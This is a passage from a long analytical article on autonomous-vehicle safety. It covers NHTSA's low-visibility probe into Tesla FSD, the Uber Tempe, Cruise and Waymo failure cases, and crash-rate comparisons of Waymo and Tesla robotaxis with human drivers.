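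Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. If so, it would help show that Tesla knew of a weakness and a remedy, and sold the cars anyway. But Electrek admits that it doesn't know what is in the document. A document with that title could be a test report or an engineer's rejected proposal. NHTSA has seen it, and the agency's description suggests that it discusses what cameras can't do, but doesn't indicate that it measures what radar would add.

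Some of the less noticed requests could reveal more:

- Request 2 asks how many miles Tesla's cars drove each month in each driving mode, which would help turn a count of crashes into a rate.
- Request 5 asks for tests in poor visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone in 2021.
- Request 8 asks how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their speed.

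Full answers might provide what the former Tesla employees' accounts of the radar removal lacked, which is a comparison with numbers in it.

In Request 16 of its letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking and whether this made the system miss more hazards. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed that investigation the day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard. If false braking does little harm and missed hazards can kill, Tesla should set the software to brake in doubtful cases.

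In the letter, NHTSA also asks about what Tesla calls "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that this technique had eliminated the cameras' trouble with glare. Tesla seems to mean that its network works from the camera chip's raw readings instead of finished pictures. That would preserve faint differences in brightness, but it can't remove light that has already scattered inside the lens, so "eliminated" is probably too strong.

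NHTSA wanted answers by 12 August. On 5 August Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Any answers Tesla sent by then have apparently not become public. In early December the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

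Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, later found three more fatal crashes in federal records in November. The records are so heavily redacted that it is hard to tell what the cars' cameras could see.

### Slowing down in bad weather

In November 2026 Tesla released version 15 of FSD, which adjusts the car's speed in bad weather. The evidence for how well this works is limited. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) describes one owner's account of driving in fog, which Musk endorsed, but the article is labelled as AI-generated from public information.

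The change does address the right step in the process. If fog hides everything more than 30 metres away, a car that reacts in half a second can stop within that distance from about 38 miles an hour, while a person who takes 1.6 seconds to react can do so only from about 27. A camera-only car can therefore drive in fog both faster and more safely than a person, as long as it adjusts its speed to what it can see. On a motorway, though, slowing to 38 is also dangerous, because the truck behind may not slow down.

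But a car can only slow down for fog it has detected. If the new speed control depends on the same software that missed glare and dust in the nine crashes, it will fail in the same conditions.

### Kittens at night

In October, Musk said Tesla's Austin taxis stop at 11 p.m. because pets are hard to see in the dark. This is a different kind of sensing failure. By the earlier estimates for Tesla's main front camera, a kitten 15 centimetres tall and 20 metres away fills about 25 pixels from top to bottom, so the problem is contrast rather than resolution.

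An attentive person would often miss the kitten too, so this looks like a limit of all vision and not only of Tesla's cameras. At 30 miles an hour, the car can stop in about 20 metres if it reacts in half a second, whereas a person needs about 34. The car could therefore detect the kitten much later than a human driver and still avoid it.

Human taxi drivers have the same handicap and work all night, so the difficulty of seeing kittens is an odd reason to stop at 11 p.m. Perhaps Tesla wants its taxis to do better than people, or perhaps low contrast makes its cars miss more than pets. Musk gave no miss rates that would help to decide between these explanations. Whatever the reason, someone who bought a car to get home from a night shift can't avoid those hours as a taxi company can.

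### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y and a Lexus fitted with lidar at a series of obstacles. The Lexus stopped every time. The Tesla stopped for a child-sized dummy standing in the road, for one that ran out, and for one in front of bright lights. But it hit the dummy in thick artificial fog and behind heavy sprayed water, and it drove through a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road beyond.

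The test had several flaws. Rober used Autopilot instead of FSD, Tesla's more advanced system. The footage shows Autopilot switching off just before the car reached the wall, and viewers argued about why. The lidar came from Luminar, which had an obvious interest in the result. Rober made only a few runs on a staged course, so the video can't show how often either car would fail. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. A Model Y with Tesla's older computer failed to detect the wall, but a Cybertruck with the newer computer and software stopped for it.

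Drivers don't meet painted walls on the road, but the test helps show whether the cameras or the software failed. The Tesla's pictures contained the information needed to detect the wall. A car 40 metres from a wall and doing 40 miles an hour gets about nine metres closer in half a second, and everything painted on the wall grows by 29% in the image. Real scenery 500 metres away would grow by less than 2%. An attentive driver would probably notice the difference, though perhaps not at once. The Tesla's software failed to use this cue, so the failure was in recognition. Paul's result fits that explanation, though the Cybertruck's newer cameras may also have helped.

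The fog and water tests are closer to NHTSA's cases. The fog and water hid the dummy from human eyes for much of the approach, so the cameras were no worse than a person at seeing it. The car's mistake was to drive at 40 miles an hour into something it couldn't see through. Lidar did better because its pulses got through, though they might not have in denser fog.

### The person at the wheel

In every fatal case here, a person was supposed to be watching. In a supervised Tesla, that person's eyes are a second kind of sensor, but they are a poor backup in fog and dust, which defeat both eyes and cameras. In glare, or with a truck across the road, a driver who is watching could do much better than the cameras did.

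Tesla has made this less likely in some ways. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see the studies behind the change. The July letter also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk told a driver he could text while using FSD, depending on the surrounding traffic. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned the company about an announcement that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

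Better software makes this problem worse before reducing it. A driver who has to correct the car every ten minutes stays alert, but after a month without trouble, the driver may not be watching when the car meets sun glare. Tesla's driverless taxis have no supervisor, so they can't fail this way, but they also lose the driver's eyes, the only sensor on board besides Tesla's own.

### Failures in plain sight

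Poor visibility did not cause most of the FSD incidents that NHTSA has collected. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. It began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. The low-visibility investigation covers nine crashes, with one injury and one death. These counts don't reliably show which problem is more common, because neither is adjusted for how far the cars drove and 44 of the 58 reports came from NHTSA's own records.

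They do show that FSD breaks traffic rules even when cameras can supply the information it needs to follow them. Traffic lights are bright, predictably placed and use colours chosen to be easy to see, so an attentive driver would seldom miss one. When FSD runs a red light, the network may have failed to recognise the signal, by misreading it or applying one meant for another lane, or it may have identified the red light and gone anyway. With an end-to-end network, even Tesla's engineers may find it hard to tell which. Neither lidar nor radar can distinguish red from green, so adding them would not have made these cars stop at the line.

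## What have the failures of cars with lidar shown?

Cars with lidar have also broken traffic rules and hit people. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise taxi dragged another along a San Francisco street in 2023. Waymo has recalled its software eight times since the start of 2024. These cases bear on whether better sensors are enough, because in most of them the sensors registered what mattered and the car still responded wrongly.

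A car has detected an object once it has received a signal from the object and located it. Understanding the object, in the sense that matters for driving, means correctly judging the consequences, such as where it will go next, how much harm a collision would do, or which traffic rule now applies.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching at about 44 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car's software combined data from radar, lidar and cameras (KPBS, 2019). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software interpreted Herzberg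 in the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as for all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
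| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The radar detected her when the car was still about 110 metres away. At 44 miles an hour, a car that reacts in half a second can stop in about 38 metres on a dry road. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the Board's finding that the software tracked her until the crash but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path".

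The wrong labels would have mattered less if the software had kept track of her movement. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It then had no estimate of her speed and assumed she was standing still. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move as objects of that kind usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane meant following the lane. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

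The car needed very little understanding of the scene to save her. Two of her positions a second apart would have shown that something was moving sideways towards its lane at walking pace, and it did not need to identify what that was. Jim Keller's proposal to treat other road users as ballistic objects would have worked here without knowing what she intended.

The software also had a poor rule for braking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. Three-tenths of a second later, it detected that the object was moving into the car's lane, which ruled out the swerve. The car was then about 23 metres away, too close to stop, but full braking would have cut the impact speed to under 20 miles an hour. Instead, the car held off braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay, called action suppression, for the software to check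 the hazard or the operator to take over. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer do so, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

Uber added the delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree before a car brakes involves the same trade-off. Uber relied on the operator to catch the hazards that the software missed. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a phone, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

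Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, testing 20 ways Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo's system used a camera and radar but no lidar, so the simpler equipment would probably have saved her.

The fault lay in how the software handled changes in its own classification of Herzberg, not in what Musk calls "sensor contention". The software did label her differently from radar and lidar data at first, but from 5.2 seconds before impact, every change of label came from the lidar data alone.

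According to Fortune, Uber told the Board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car was then nearly 80 metres away, about twice the distance it needed to stop. The estimate is Uber's own, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020, so the revised software was never proven in a taxi service. But the estimate is good evidence that the sensors had supplied enough information.

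### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about six metres with her underneath, reaching about seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged both which part of the car hit her and the car's own position. The software treated the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually sensible, but to stay where it was after a frontal one.

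Part of the problem was that the car had no good view of the space beneath it. But a camera on its left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known a serious collision had happened and would have stopped to check.

A driver would have known that a person who was in front of the car a moment ago and is now nowhere in view is probably under it. Babies have this ability to keep track of hidden objects. A car can have a crude version of it, a rule that it stays still after hitting a person until someone has located that person. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep them stationary after collisions of this kind. How well the change would have worked in driverless service is unknown, because Cruise had not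 resumed that service when General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise wrote that one of the DMV's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging of the pedestrian at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about it by then, according to Luu's notes on the investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had also hired. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives. The episode is a reason for caution about every case in which the public account comes mainly from the company, including most of Waymo's.

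### Solid objects that Waymo's cars hit

Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and it announced two more in November. A Waymo recall is usually a software update or a new restriction on where the cars may drive. Waymo owns the cars, so it can often make the change before it files the paperwork.

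The earliest recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that put it across two lanes, and two Waymos hit the pickup a few minutes apart. The cars had detected the pickup, but trucks rarely move that way, and Waymo explained that the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because it wasn't facing the direction it was travelling.

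In May 2024 an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at eight miles an hour. Waymo's software gives objects a damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting them would do. It had given this one a low score, so it must have detected the pole. The pole had no kerb in front of it, and the car's map didn't mark a hard edge between it and the alley. Waymo recalled 672 cars, corrected the scoring and added such edges to its maps.

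In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after 16 minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. No one was hurt. Sensing may have contributed to some of the collisions. If lidar pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, they land 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so many of them would miss a thin chain. At that distance, a chain one centimetre thick would be nearly two pixels wide in Tesla's main front camera, so a camera may be the better sensor for thin chains. But NHTSA had opened its investigation in 2024 partly because some of the objects were clearly visible and a competent driver would have avoided them. Waymo had already updated the software in late 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025.

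### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes this to a software feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the school bus's way and made it drive on.

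The feature had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The change made the cars worse at one of their most important tasks, and Waymo knew of 12 citations that resulted. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed an update that stopped the cars from prioritizing the bus's progress over their duty to wait.

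Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the software update. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin when she asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software. Austin school officials counted at least five incidents after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

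The review does not show that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA hasn't published the total, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. In its 2025 filing, Waymo said that every citation it linked to the defect came before 17 November. If that is right, the later incidents had a different cause, and the cars could misread a stopped bus in more than one way.

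### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Its sensors and recognition had worked, and the error was the decision to continue. While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather information and its maps to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood.

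That April, Waymo's cars also began driving into closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix of cars passing ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

A car that drives between cones has usually located them but missed that a row of cones closes the space behind it, even if that space is empty and smooth. Waymo said in its filing that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The repair improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures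 and gave its remote staff more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. It noted that cars had kept entering closures despite an earlier restriction and the repairs that followed, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

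Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with 11 incidents in 40 days, after 13 in the spring. None of the autumn incidents involved a collision or an injury. Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in that time, so the incident rate can't be calculated.

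On 19 November Waymo filed a recall for the closed lanes that covered all 4,488 of its cars. It had no repair yet, so the cars are staying off freeways. The same day it filed another recall about police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The car had evidently recognized the gesture but did not treat it as still applying when the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a repair on 6 November, too recently to judge whether it works.

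### A child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports that both NHTSA and the Board are investigating. Waymo said at the time that the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before the impact.

At 17 miles an hour, a car that reacts in half a second needs about eight metres to stop, so the child probably appeared closer than that. It is unclear whether the car should have been going that fast past double-parked vehicles while parents were dropping off their children at a school, though many careful drivers would have gone slower.

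### Which repairs have lasted?

Waymo has not had to recall its cars again for towed trucks, utility poles or gates. Those repairs dealt with physical objects, and engineers could say quite precisely what was wrong with the software. A pole stays solid, so a corrected score or a line on a map stays correct.

Waymo's recurring problems involve school buses and freeway closures, where people give instructions to other people. Road crews arrange cones differently every night, and a map made in the morning may be wrong by the evening. As with other rare situations, a fix based on past examples may not cover the next arrangement. These repeated failures are the best evidence in Waymo's record for critics who think that a car needs something closer to human understanding.

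But some of these failures have a more ordinary explanation. In both filings, Waymo described software that prioritized the wrong goal. One car moved out of a bus's way when it should have waited, and another entered a closed lane to avoid a different hazard. Uber's delay before braking was a similar choice, since its engineers had ranked a smooth ride above a quick response to a doubtful hazard. Engineers can change such priorities without making a car think like a person, although changing one can disrupt another, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed.

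### Does the missing ability have to be biological?

The Uber crash is the clearest evidence that detecting a person is not enough to avoid hitting her. The car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her and kept going, so lidar by itself does not make a car safe. In that sense, the critics who say that understanding matters are right.

The cases give much weaker support to the further claim that only something like a brain could supply the understanding. Uber's software needed to remember where an object had been, and Cruise's needed a rule against moving after a collision. Waymo fixed the pole problem with a better score and a better map. None of these repairs copied anything in human vision, though they reproduced a few of its results. A person handles all of these situations with one general ability, while engineers have to fix them one at a time, and nobody yet knows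 whether they can fix them all.

The cases also don't show that lidar contributes little. Suppose a camera-only car has ten failures of sensing and ten of understanding in some number of miles, and lidar prevents nine of the sensing failures. The total falls from 20 to 11, but ten of those 11 are failures of understanding, so someone who read only the crash reports of the car with lidar would conclude that its sensors hardly mattered. Waymo's recalls are full of misjudged buses and cones partly because its cars seldom fail to detect things.

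## How do the two kinds of car compare with human drivers?

Crash reports show how a car fails, but judging whether it is safer than a human driver requires a crash rate. The rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so it depends on which crashes count and which roads the cars use. Waymo publishes enough about both for outsiders to check its comparison with human drivers, while Tesla publishes much less about its driverless taxis.

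### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,020 crashes in which someone was hurt. Its own cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% rarer, and those involving cyclists were 86% rarer. The figures include crashes regardless of who caused them.

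The reduction in injury crashes is larger for some types of crash than others. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had about 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals don't separate those in which a Waymo ran into another vehicle from those in which another driver hit it from behind.

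### How Waymo works out the human rate

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover the freeway trips that California stopped in November.

Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and taxis spend a lot of time in them, so the researchers weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. They can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more per mile late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison understates the cars' advantage.

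NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own to the regulator. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this and gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The correction is debatable because it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes that set off an airbag, and its rate for those is also 82% lower than the human rate.

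The researchers also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad if compared with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so this mistake makes a robotaxi's crash rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

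Waymo's cars also drive many of their miles empty, with nobody inside to injure. That can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board.

### What outside researchers find

Waymo's method has passed peer review, although Waymo's own staff wrote the largest of the published papers. That paper covers 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records, which avoids the correction for unreported crashes. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars account for very little of Waymo's advantage.

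The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies must report even trivial contact between a self-driving car and something else, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* first narrowed 736 reported crashes to the 22% that would likely have led to a police report. Of those, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the resulting rates at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

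Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical, and notes that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort than data on human crashes. IIHS did have to use judgement, but even if it had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as it kept, Waymo's rate would be 2.56, still 37% below the human rate.

The results for individual cities agree less well. The table compares Waymo's injury figures, which run to June 2026, with the reductions from the IIHS study of 2021 to 2024, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The Austin result comes from Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

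| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | People, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's estimate | IIHS estimate, all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | More than people |

The results for Austin probably disagree because Waymo had driven few miles there by the end of 2024. The San Francisco gap may be partly due to IIHS including minor crashes, which Waymo's cars may not avoid as well as serious ones. The human crash rate Waymo uses for San Francisco may also be too high. It is more than three times the rate for Phoenix, perhaps partly because it is weighted towards dense districts. Even if it were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had 80%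 fewer injury crashes. So Waymo's cars are very likely safer than average drivers on these streets, but the percentage depends a lot on the method.

Quartz (2026) adds another limit, which is that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

### An always-attentive driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's tougher standard is NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. It starts to react when another road user does something unexpected, and takes longer when the danger develops gradually. Waymo's researchers fitted these reaction times to those of real people in recorded traffic conflicts.

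In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested this attentive driver on computer reconstructions of 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, putting it in the place of the person who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. In the same situations, Waymo's software avoided 12 and cut the risk by 93%. In an earlier reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it.

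A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, and Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulation. The company can't repeat the comparison with real crash rates, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

The simulated attentive driver avoided most of these crashes with ordinary eyesight, so most of the improvement didn't require extra sensors. This supports Tesla's argument that a computer that never looks away should do much better than people, but it doesn't show that Tesla's cameras and network can recognise a hazard as reliably as an attentive person.

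### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's safety figures mostly cover supervised Full Self-Driving. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver was one every 700,000 miles, about seven times the rate. Tesla calculates that average from federal estimates of miles driven and vehicles in collisions, correctly counting vehicles rather than crashes.

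But the average American car is a poor comparison because, as Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, it is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Tesla also gives a figure for its own cars without such features, but these were built before 2014. A better comparison is with newer Teslas that people drive themselves. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports one major collision every 2.2 million miles for these cars, which reduces FSD's advantage from about seven times to 2.3 times. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of safety studies, similarly reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

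That would still be a large benefit, but drivers decide when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the hardest miles count as manual driving.

The figures also can't be set beside those of a driverless car, because they measure the software and the person together. If the software would cause *e* crashes per mile by itself and the person prevents a share *c* of them, the recorded rate is

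$$r = e\,(1 - c)$$

A rate of one collision every 5.1 million miles could mean that the software is that safe without help, or that it would crash every 51,000 miles if drivers didn't prevent 99 of every 100 crashes. To tell which, we would need Tesla to publish how often drivers step in to prevent a crash.

The Tesla and Waymo figures also cover different roads. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that 42% of Tesla's supervised miles were off the highway by October 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, where junctions and pedestrians make driving harder.

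Critics also make a mistake when they rely on crash counts. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, including four fatal ones. Motorhead found that airbag crashes off the highway had nearly tripled in a year. Both counts would rise if people used the system much more, even if it stayed equally safe, so neither shows a worsening crash rate without the miles driven.

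### Tesla's driverless taxis

When Tesla's taxi service had driven only about 7,000 miles in 2025, it had already reported three crashes. That is one every 2,300 miles, but three crashes can't establish a rate. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate and the expected number is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

This is the Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses. If the expected number of crashes were 8.77, there would be a one in 40 chance of three or fewer. If it were 0.62, there would be a one in 40 chance of three or more. The range between these two values is the 95% confidence interval. Over 7,000 miles, that means anything from one crash every 800 miles to one every 11,000. The highest rate in that range is 14 times the lowest, so the three crashes showed very little about the true rate.

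By February 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) called that nearly four times the human rate. The comparison was unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies report tiny bumps that people never would. But it also favored Tesla, because the cars had carried safety monitors for nearly all of those miles.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January. In July it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July in NHTSA's reports, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

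Motorhead's latest count, which runs to the end of September, is 43 crashes since the launch, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had one crash every 83,000 miles over nearly two million miles, with a 95% interval of 56,000 to 130,000. The newsletter says that crashes are growing faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage announcements suggest the opposite. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) dates the millionth unsupervised mile to early September. The crash rate was therefore about 24 per million miles up to late July, 15 in August and six or seven in September.

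Many of Tesla's crashes are trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes involving the Cybercab, half of them driverless. They include a collision with a pothole at 5 miles an hour and one with an SUV at 0.4. IIHS found that 22% of other companies' crashes were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would be that serious, or 2.6 per million miles. The interval around that estimate is 0.8 to 5.8, which includes both Waymo's rate of 1.28 and the human rate of 4.06. Sorting Tesla's own crash descriptions one by one would give a better figure than borrowing the share from other companies.

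Tesla's result is slightly better for injury crashes. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent an injured person to hospital. Waymo's human rate for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, which would mean six or seven in two million miles. With one crash, the confidence interval for Tesla's rate has an upper limit of 2.8 per million miles, just under the human rate. With two, the limit would be 3.6, so changing a single crash from "unknown" to "injured" would be enough to remove the evidence that Tesla's cars do better than people. Tesla's Austin taxis also didn't run late at night during this period, so they avoided the hours when people crash most per mile. Loynds reports that the service now runs all day and night, which will make later figures more informative.

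A remote Tesla employee was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes, and in four of those the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, as Loynds notes, because crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo's remote staff advise the car without steering it.

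Tesla's December total of 10 million autonomous miles can't be used with these 43 crashes to calculate a crash rate, because the crash data end in September. Kothari adds that the mileage total may include test driving from before paid rides began.

### Why deaths are so hard to compare

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, by a figure often used in such calculations. A fleet that has had no deaths hasn't shown that it does better until it has driven far enough for luck to be an unlikely explanation. If its true rate were as high as 1.09, the chance of *m* miles without a death would be

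$$e^{-1.09 \times 10^{-8}\, m}$$

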